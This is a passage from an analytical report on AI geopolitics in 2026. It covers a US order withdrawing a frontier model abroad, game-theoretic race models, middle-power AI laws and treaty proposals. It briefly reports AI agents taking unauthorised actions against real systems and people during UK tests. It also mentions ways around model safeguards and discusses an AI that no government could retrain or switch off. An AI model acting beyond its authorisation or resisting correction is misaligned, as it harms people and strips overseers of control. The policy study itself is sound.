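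Even if the safety case was sound, it does not explain why the order covered every country. A government worried about the safeguards would have restricted American users too, since an American criminal can get around a filter as easily as a foreign one. If the worry was Chinese or Russian intelligence, an exception for close allies would have kept most of the protection, provided those allies could stop the models from being passed on. The department seems to have chosen a rule it could impose in a day.

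### What happens to safety when buyers leave

Fable 5 reaches users through services that Anthropic can change, so the company could add a filter for everyone at once and pass blocked requests to a weaker model. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people run. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Users can alter the model, including by removing its safeguards.

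Test results can make this problem look smaller than it is. In July, British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 try to exploit 41 recent software flaws. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. But the testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. An ordinary attacker would face those safeguards, and so might find Kimi K3 more useful.

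Buyers who leave also stop influencing the leaders. In the earlier customer example, once the market loses half its value, the remaining buyers can no longer make both leaders play Safe, even if they all insist on a safety test. Washington would also have less say over how the departing countries use AI.

How many buyers leave depends on how likely they think another withdrawal is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model is worth 10 units a year to a country, but nothing in a year when access ends. An open-weight model alone is worth 6. Keeping an open-weight model in reserve alongside the American one costs 1 unit a year, so a country with both gets 9 units if access continues and 5 if it ends. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

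| Expected chance of losing access | American model only | American model with a reserve | Open-weight model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 8.8 | 6 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6 |

On these figures, a reserve is worthwhile when the chance of losing access is above about 17 per cent, and leaving altogether is worthwhile only when it is above 75 per cent. One interruption of under three weeks would probably persuade many governments to prepare a fallback, but few to give up American models. These thresholds depend on how good the fallback is. If an open-weight model alone were worth 8 units and a reserve were correspondingly better, leaving would become the best choice when the chance of losing access reached 50 per cent.

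### What a reason to keep buyers could do

The same fear of losing customers can push the United States towards clearer rules. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant power does better if it can commit to using less of its power, because other countries then stay in its network. For the United States, that would mean publishing the conditions for withdrawing a model, giving notice where possible and exempting countries that meet agreed security standards.

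Published criteria could also make developers more careful. In the two-player matrix, playing Fast earns one unit more than playing Safe. Suppose a ban on foreign sales reduces a developer's payoff by 3 units. If careful and careless developers each have a 20 per cent chance of a ban, each expects to lose 0.6 units, and Fast is still better by one unit. The threat of a ban makes Safe the better choice only if a careless developer's chance of a ban is more than 33 percentage points higher than a careful developer's. A government can create that difference by telling developers in advance what safeguards they need.

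It is unclear whether the June order was a punishment for carelessness. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. According to Axios, the administration says the company did not respond seriously when it heard about the problem. Another developer trying to avoid the same treatment would not know whether to build better filters or respond to officials faster.

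Clear rules have a drawback, since a government that promises notice cannot act the same day if a model turns out to be dangerous. It could keep an emergency power for severe cases, but would then have to define "severe". Anthropic has proposed a way to do this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each method of getting round a model's safeguards by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

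### What the US government changed afterwards

Washington withdrew the controls without publishing criteria for using them again. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Under the order, federal agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to let them examine a model for up to 30 days, according to Compliance Week. The framework was due in August.

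After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared voluntary industry standard. These commitments may well improve safety, because government testers could find a weakness before release, when fixing it does not interrupt anyone's work. But they depend on the company's cooperation, and they are promises to the American government.

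The government still has the legal power behind the June letter. On 29 July the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products at short notice. Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, argued on its website that without a law the government can regulate AI companies only by stretching tools such as export controls. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models the public may use.

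As a modest improvement, Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control category stating which technical abilities concern it, so that all developers know the limits. China already publishes its requirements for AI services offered to the public, and companies had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Those rules include controls on political content and don't guarantee access for foreign users, but developers can read them before a launch.

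After access returned, Congress and the administration were still considering licences and export controls for the most powerful models, according to NCUSCR, an American organisation that works on relations with China. The voluntary reviews give foreign governments no notice of a withdrawal and no means of appeal. If a review delays a model's release, foreign buyers at least avoid building on it and then losing it.

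## AI rules outside the United States and China, and whether developers move to avoid them

Governments that depend on foreign AI can also make rules for it. The usual prediction is that they will avoid strict rules, because AI companies can go elsewhere and each government wants to keep or attract them. If so, third countries make a two-player race more dangerous, since developers in the two leading countries always have somewhere to play Fast.

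### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

American politics offers some support for the prediction. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such moves, that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rival.

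Abiri, a law professor, argues that this belief fails even as a national security policy because it rests on three false promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up something permanent for a short-lived advantage. On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri also expects dropping safeguards to make countries less secure, because dangerous capabilities spread to rivals and criminals while the rules that might have contained them are gone.

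The reply about innovation has the weakest support, because much of the research behind it is about environmental regulation. The point about short leads will not persuade anyone who thinks a few months could decide the contest, as in AI 2027. Abiri's examples come mainly from the United States and China, so they provide little evidence about whether other countries have deregulated.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

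*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, offers the most detailed evidence on AI rules outside the United States and China. It covers the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills that the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions had published by 30 July 2026. For each provision on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, it records who had to do what and whether the provision was legally binding. It also records where a full search found no provisions. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

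The study covers four areas:

- assessing systemic risks, such as a disaster or the failure of a whole sector
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

The paper identifies 382 provisions on AI in 101 documents. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas if the EU rules that bind France and Germany are counted as theirs (the figure in the paper's conclusion is fifteen). Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those.

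Binding rules on model developers are rarer still. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to model developers. One is in the EU AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. According to the paper's summary, however, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty on developers. That is probably right in substance, because under Article 30 companies are only expected to try to get certain AI certified. Ninety of the 136 provisions let companies or agencies assess themselves, and most name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing it.

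The EU was bound to score well because the researchers built their four areas partly from the EU AI Act. They also counted provisions, which measures how much a document contains, not how strict it is. A rule's legal form also doesn't always match its force in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence.

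### Loosening, caution or lack of leverage

A study of one moment cannot show directly whether rules are getting looser. But before 2024 none of the twenty had binding, economy-wide risk-assessment duties for developers of general-purpose models, and by mid-2026 the EU and South Korea did. That is a small move towards stricter rules during the AI race.

Most other rules could be weak because governments are cautious about driving companies away. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, the mapping study found twelve binding British provisions on general-purpose AI, all in online safety and criminal law, and none placed a duty on a model's developer. A Canadian expert said Canada prefers sector-by-sector rules because it prioritises commercialising AI.

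Countries with larger AI industries have mostly chosen voluntary rules. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, whose industries are smaller than most, have drafted the most demanding bills outside the EU, but none of these bills has passed. Two Chilean experts said the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported Chile's bill, which businesses, academics and civil society groups had all opposed.

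Governments may also lack leverage over foreign developers. They write binding rules for actors within their reach, such as online platforms and courts. About half of the prohibitions on particular uses of AI are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the prohibitions on what a model can do. A regulator can take away a bank's licence, but it has no similar power over a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou. If Kenya banned a model, the ban would mainly hurt Kenyans. In the earlier customer example, a country with a small share of the market changes nothing if it alone insists on a test.

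Britain and Japan are large markets and could impose conditions on sales, so caution seems more likely than lack of leverage to explain their weak AI rules. For most smaller countries, lack of leverage is the more likely explanation. Calling their weak rules deregulation would be misleading, because they never had strong ones.

### Three laws compared

The EU, South Korea and Japan have each passed a general AI law, with very different demands on developers.

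| | European Union | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, 2024, amended in 2026 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI promotion law, 2025 |
| Frontier models covered | Those presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Those above 10²⁶ calculations that are also state of the art and pose severe risks | No separate class |
| Duties on their developers | Test models, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and run a system for managing them | Cooperate with government AI policy |
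| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |

South Korea's AI law covers foreign companies, and large ones must appoint a local representative. But a developer that neglects its safety duties is fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem, and the $20,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It presented the law as groundwork for making South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers, and said it had kept regulation to the necessary minimum.

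The law does not require developers to report serious incidents either. According to the mapping study, the only Korean provision on such reporting is voluntary guidance for financial companies, though a draft notice under the law may partly address this.

Japan's government explained its AI law by pointing out that the country lagged in developing and using AI and that many people were worried about the technology. It wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The law lets the government investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and give companies guidance, but it leaves punishment to existing laws. Competition shaped this choice, as is usually predicted, but Japan had no stricter AI law to relax, so its rules were light from the start.

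### What the EU postponed

In July 2026, the EU relaxed AI rules it had already adopted. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the rules on high-risk AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products. Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support this.

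Other changes made the law stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine bans, including a new one on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The new ban took effect in December 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendment also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The amendment did not change the timetable for frontier developers' duties, which had applied since August 2025.

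The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, supports this, reporting that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

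But competition also played a part. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, called the amendment a step towards "a more competitive European Union". In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the amendment gave them 16 months for most high-risk systems.

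Critics of the AI Act think it is still too strict. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. If the EU had been racing to deregulate, its critics would probably have got more substantial changes.

### Will the EU enforce its rules?

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

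In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Euronews covered the dispute in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The incidents are a difficult test because the AI Act covers models that a company places on the EU market, and a rule tied to sales is less effective for a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

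How much the threat of enforcement matters depends on whether companies believe it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. If all users trust AI, a developer does better by complying when

punishment × chance that the regulator enforces > cost of precautions.

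In the two-player matrix, precautions lower a developer's payoff by 1 unit. If losing the European market would lower it by 1.5 units (an invented number), the threat works only if the developer thinks the chance of enforcement is above two in three, and even a much larger penalty would fail if the developer expected no enforcement.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that regulators will enforce AI rules. In its basic version, a regulator benefits when people adopt AI and bears a cost to write and enforce rules. If adoption is worth 4 units to the regulator and enforcement costs 1, it gets 3 if it enforces and 4 if it does not, so it does not enforce. This happens without any foreign rival, so weak enforcement alone is not evidence of a race between countries.

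The result can reverse if the government rewards regulators that catch unsafe developers, or if users refuse AI when regulators have a bad reputation. In the second case, as long as developers comply, a lax regulator gets a payoff of 0 and one that enforces gets 3. European governments want their companies to adopt AI quickly, so the AI Office may face the basic model's incentive to be lax unless European buyers care whether it enforces the rules.

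### Threats to leave and actual moves

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by the German initiative appliedAI, 16 per cent said they were considering moving out of the EU or giving up AI development. Such answers don't commit companies to anything, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to give them.

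Some companies have withheld products from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because the rules there were unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using those image features. Meta's main dispute with European regulators at the time was over data protection, specifically training AI on users' posts. Apple delayed its AI features in Europe in 2024 because of competition law and introduced them the next year. These decisions hurt European customers, but neither company was avoiding a safety test.

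Developers' moves between countries have had more to do with the rivalry between the United States and China than with AI rules. Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off most of its staff in China. American limits on investment in Chinese AI seem to have been a stronger motive than any safety rule. Manus still faced Chinese oversight after the move. When Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, China's commerce ministry then announced a review of the sale.

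Chinese developers have also moved work abroad without moving their headquarters. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that companies including Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Third countries made this regulatory arbitrage possible by hosting the data centres. The controls were meant to slow China down and did not require anyone to build AI more carefully. Avoiding them could still reduce safety if American safety depends on having a lead, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

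There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving training to another country to escape a safety rule. Developers build data centres where they can get electricity, chips, land and money quickly. Some may well choose sites with lax environmental or planning rules, but those rules do not concern how the AI behaves. The sites in the Gulf came with extra security conditions.

Developers would have gained little by moving. Most frontier developers are in the United States and, unlike the developers in the earlier relocation example, have no federal fine to escape. The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market "irrespective of whether" they are based there, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that trains its model in Texas or Abu Dhabi therefore has the same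 duties when it sells in Paris.

Frontier training is also much harder to move abroad than encryption work was in the 1990s. California's 2025 law, SB 53, is a limited test of whether developers would move to avoid regulation. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. But publishing a framework takes little effort. A rule that forced companies to slow their research would be a much better test, and no country has tried one.

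### Do the EU's rules spread?

Strict rules could also spread to countries that never adopted them, as happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect.

Christoph (2026), whose argument the mapping study summarises, doubts that AI developers will apply European standards worldwide. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum their own law requires. Following two standards is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

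The study also cites Iradukunda (2025), who disagrees. Iradukunda argues that companies that signed the EU's code of practice will use its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

Christoph's and Iradukunda's positions are closer than they appear. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risks may require changes to the model, if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. Whether a rule has effects outside Europe therefore depends on the duty it imposes. A developer can limit a report on training data to Europe, but a test that finds a dangerous ability before release benefits everyone if the developer fixes the model rather than only adding a filter for European users. Filters are a weak point in Iradukunda's argument, because a company that runs its model on its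 own servers can apply different filters in different countries.

A company can also avoid the choice by not selling in Europe, as Meta did with some models. The code has limited reach. Meta refused to sign it, and the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to make such codes generally valid. Signing does not give a developer a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. Only official standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any on general-purpose models.

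The EU's AI Act has spread little. South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the study to have adopted its approach of placing duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The Korean threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean category. Chile's government modelled its bill closely on the AI Act, but the bill has stalled.

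According to the mapping study, Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation, argues that the AI Act has faltered, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international agreement can bind an American government that sees control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. EU technology rules once spread partly because few politicians abroad paid attention, and that has changed. Leicht concludes that using domestic rules to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now counterproductive, and that middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI.

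The study points out that most of them already do. Leicht's prediction about enforcement has held up less well so far, since the AI Office sent its first requests for information within three weeks of getting its powers. But those requests are a small step, and the real test of Leicht's view would be a recall of an American model. A European recall would make carelessness more expensive for the developer, but American customers would still have the model, and the developer could still use it for its own research.

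### What public testing bodies can compel

Several governments have set up bodies to test AI models instead of ordering developers to do so. The best known, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests what frontier models can do, looks for ways around their safeguards, and measures how much they add to a person's existing ability to do things such as make a weapon. In July 2026 the institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

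The institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit, according to the mapping study. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or order a change. It can publish what it finds, which gives developers who want to avoid an embarrassing launch a reason to listen. Private testers work under similar voluntary arrangements, and some report that they get days with a model instead of weeks.

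Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results. The office also pays outside specialists, including METR, an American evaluation group that advises it on assessing whether humans could lose control of a model.

One advantage of voluntary testing is that a developer may share more with a body that cannot punish it. India's AI guidelines apply the same reasoning to a planned national incident database, which would carry no threat of penalty. But cooperation lasts only as long as the developer finds it worthwhile, and it is most likely to end when a race is close and a test might delay a release.

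Governments can make it harder for developers to avoid AI rules by attaching those rules to government contracts. A 2026 Japanese guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to have it checked before release and again after a major update. The guideline sets no fines, but a supplier that refuses can lose the contract. Companies that don't want Japanese government contracts can ignore it.

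## Plans for middle powers to act together

Britain's testing institute cannot make developers hand over a model, and a Kenyan ban on one would mainly hurt Kenyans. Such countries might have more influence if they acted together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that as a group they can preserve some choice. Four recent proposals for joint action differ most on whether the United States and China have to agree first.

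### A treaty without the leaders' consent

Amadori and co-authors, who named the "Vassal's Wager" and thought it a poor one, offer an alternative in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. Middle powers would sign a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including the two leaders. It would work in steps:

1. Countries sign, but nothing takes effect until the members have at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. Early signatories therefore do not have to face a superpower alone.
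2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. If a country pursues dangerous AI research outside an agreed inspection system, all members penalise it at once. The penalties rise from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

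Under this plan, the superpowers are expected to respond because staying out puts them at a greater disadvantage as the group grows. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, leaving the one outside isolated.

The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce nearly 30 per cent of world output but have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* (Alliance of Democracies, 2026) proposes a coalition with a similar share of the world economy. Such a group would probably need India, which has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people and belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led grouping.

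A group of the minimum size might also be too small to change the leaders' choices through trade alone. The United States and China produce about 43 per cent of world output, so a group with 20 per cent has about a third of the rest. If countries buy AI in proportion to their GDP, the treaty would start with about a third of the third-country market. In the earlier customer example, Safe became the best reply to a Fast rival only when 56 per cent of that market insisted on a safety test, and the best reply to a Safe rival only at 83 per cent.

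It would then depend on export controls and, as a last resort, force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider deterrence worth studying, warn that a state may fire missiles at a rival's data centre to keep its threats credible, and so risk nuclear escalation. Amadori and co-authors also admit that their plan depends critically on timing. A superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept huge temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

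### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, begin with the two leaders instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In their draft of November 2025, the United States and China run an Executive Council, which can later admit other states with power over AI development. Members accept three main limits:

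- They ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².
- They allow no more than 16 advanced chips together, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- They ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

The draft restricts research as well as chips because research that makes training more efficient would weaken the chip limits. Sixteen chips that each do about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second would need two years to do 10²⁴ calculations. But the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After three more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about four weeks.

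The two leaders would sign an agreement because they feared a disaster and could check on each other, but they would also need third countries to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up. As with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, the leaders gain more from restraint if other countries also hold back.

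The draft would offer those countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and use sanctions where that failed. MIRI has since added technical help for poorer countries and import bans on AI services from outside the group. Middle powers would therefore be accepting rules that others had largely set, unless they controlled something the Council needed.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement today, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, also argues that the two countries cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks, but thinks they can cooperate without trust or consensus.

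### Help in exchange for access

Forethought, a research organisation, assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the American economy could then dwarf all others. It advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to use the fact that Washington needs them to beat China. In the first stage of its plan they would support the United States and insist on the same commercial access to frontier models as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could obtain it in several ways:

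- They could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access. AI companies might welcome this because it would strengthen their position against their own government.
- They could adopt AI widely and buy large stakes in the companies, which would then lose more by cutting them off.
- They could keep a credible option of selling chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.
- Much later, they could demand "kill switches", meaning the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access.

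The second stage is a backup in case the first fails. The allies would demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States or China overpower them. Forethought argues, optimistically, that the United States would give up little, since it could still become as rich as it liked, and would gain peaceful cooperation.

The pessimistic argument seems stronger. The promise binds Washington only if no later government can retrain, switch off or replace the AI. Forethought concedes that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, and that checking it would be like predicting the winner of a civil war. Most safety proposals try to prevent an AI that nobody can switch off.

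### The Manchester Compact

The British government's plan is much more modest. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies that includes both leaders, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails:

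- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves useful purposes and that criminals and other bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain can influence other countries through the G20 agenda and the knowledge of its AI Security Institute. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The institute has told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

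The compact does not penalize a leader that ignores it. It would appeal to the leaders by offering them information about each other's accidents and a common standard. The standard could matter more than it seems because, as the model of Broner and colleagues suggests, compatible rules would let countries insist on a test without choosing a side.

But the G20 works by consensus, so either leader can block the compact. According to *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), Britain needs both on board. It has some experience of this, since both their countries signed a declaration on AI safety at its 2023 summit. Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing may doubt that, since Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica.

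### How long the levers would last

Three of the four plans rely on middle powers having something the leaders would not want to lose. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that a middle power consider specialising in one part of the AI supply chain. The strongest positions are in chips. The table gives rough estimates of how long each source of leverage would last if the leaders set out to replace it.

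| Lever | Main holder | Substitute | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the smallest chip features | Netherlands | A Chinese prototype | Five to ten years |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan | TSMC's own plants in Arizona, other chip makers | Three to five years for the United States, longer for China |
| Fast memory | South Korea | Micron in the United States, new Chinese producers | Two to four years for the United States, longer for China |
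| Chip-making materials and equipment | Japan | New suppliers in either country | A few years |
| Market access | The EU and other large buyers | The leaders' home markets | Until a leader expects to win soon |
| Data-centre sites and energy | The Gulf states and others | New power stations and grids at home | A few years for the United States, little effect on China |

According to MIRI, the chip levers are strong because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest transistors, TSMC makes almost all AI processors, and two Korean companies and Micron dominate fast memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype of ASML's machine, but that people close to the project did not expect working chips until about 2030. China has lacked these machines since 2019, when the Dutch government let an export licence lapse, so replacing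 them would take about a decade on that timeline.

Amadori and co-authors expect a superpower to build its own supply chain within a few years, while Scher and colleagues write that it might take "a decade or more". The longer estimate is for a world that has dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, whereas the United States would start with many of the necessary companies. Even so, China's experience is closer to the longer estimate.

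An embargo on chip sales also takes time to slow the leader, because the leader keeps the chips it already has. Suppose the leader's stock of chips would otherwise double each year, and better algorithms continue to cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. Its effective computing power would then grow sixfold a year. If an embargo froze the stock, effective computing power would still triple each year, growing 81-fold over four years. Without the embargo, the leader would reach that level in about two and a half years, so four years of embargo would delay it by about 18 months. The delay would be longer if researchers needed new chips to find better algorithms.

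The levers also affect the two leaders unequally. China already cannot buy ASML's best machines or, legally, the best American-designed chips, so a new embargo would fall mostly on the United States. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Eric Schmidt, Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, reports that the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing grid, while China has plenty of electricity but lacks the most advanced chips. A country that offers electricity therefore has influence over American companies but hardly any over Chinese ones. Neither leader can yet replace TSMC.

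Cheap electricity may also give middle powers little leverage. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to plans in which Europe offers American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return for models. A host country can threaten to cut off a data centre, but once it depends on that data centre for its own AI, doing so would hurt both sides.

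Market access doesn't lose its value as leverage in the same way, because neither leader can build a substitute for foreign customers. It stops working if a leader no longer cares about revenue. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that strict regulation abroad would still leave the leaders their home markets, which might be enough to sustain progress, but that investment would probably be less ambitious.

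### What the Netherlands and Japan did with their lever

Japan and the Netherlands have already used their position in the chip supply chain, and how they did so is evidence of how independently they can act. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, it asked both countries to do the same, and by early 2023 they had agreed. Japan put 23 types of equipment under export control in July 2023, and Dutch licensing rules for some of ASML's older machines took effect that September.

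The Dutch rules covered fewer machines than Washington wanted. In October 2023 the United States applied its own rules to more ASML models, which it could do because they contain American parts. The Dutch government extended its licensing to those models in September 2024, taking over export decisions that Washington had been making. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a general American policy of pressing allies to align on controls and standards.

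The Netherlands and Japan could therefore influence the timing and scope of the controls but did not choose a different direction. Both had their own worries about Chinese military technology, so they may not have acted against their will, but their choice is a bad sign for plans that need them to refuse the United States. Neither government appears to have withheld equipment from an American company or made any sale depend on how carefully the buyer develops AI. ASML also makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could interrupt production of the machines the Dutch might threaten to withhold.

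### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much these levers matter depends on how AI develops. In October 2026 Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sorted the possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by how far the top models are ahead of cheap or freely available ones, a gap they call the "frontier premium". The last column of the table is an inference from the race models and cases above.

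| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Third countries' influence on the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Almost none, except for countries that supply an essential part |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Some, because the leaders still need customers and suppliers for years |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Considerable, but with little time to coordinate |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Greatest, because buyers can switch and nobody expects a decisive win |

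Third countries matter least in Chokepoint World, the scenario closest to the two-player models. In it, a small group of companies builds systems that others cannot easily copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and Washington has the motive and means to restrict access. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of this in the order of June 2026. Under these conditions, most countries cannot build a good substitute, and their markets are too small to outweigh the prize of winning the race.

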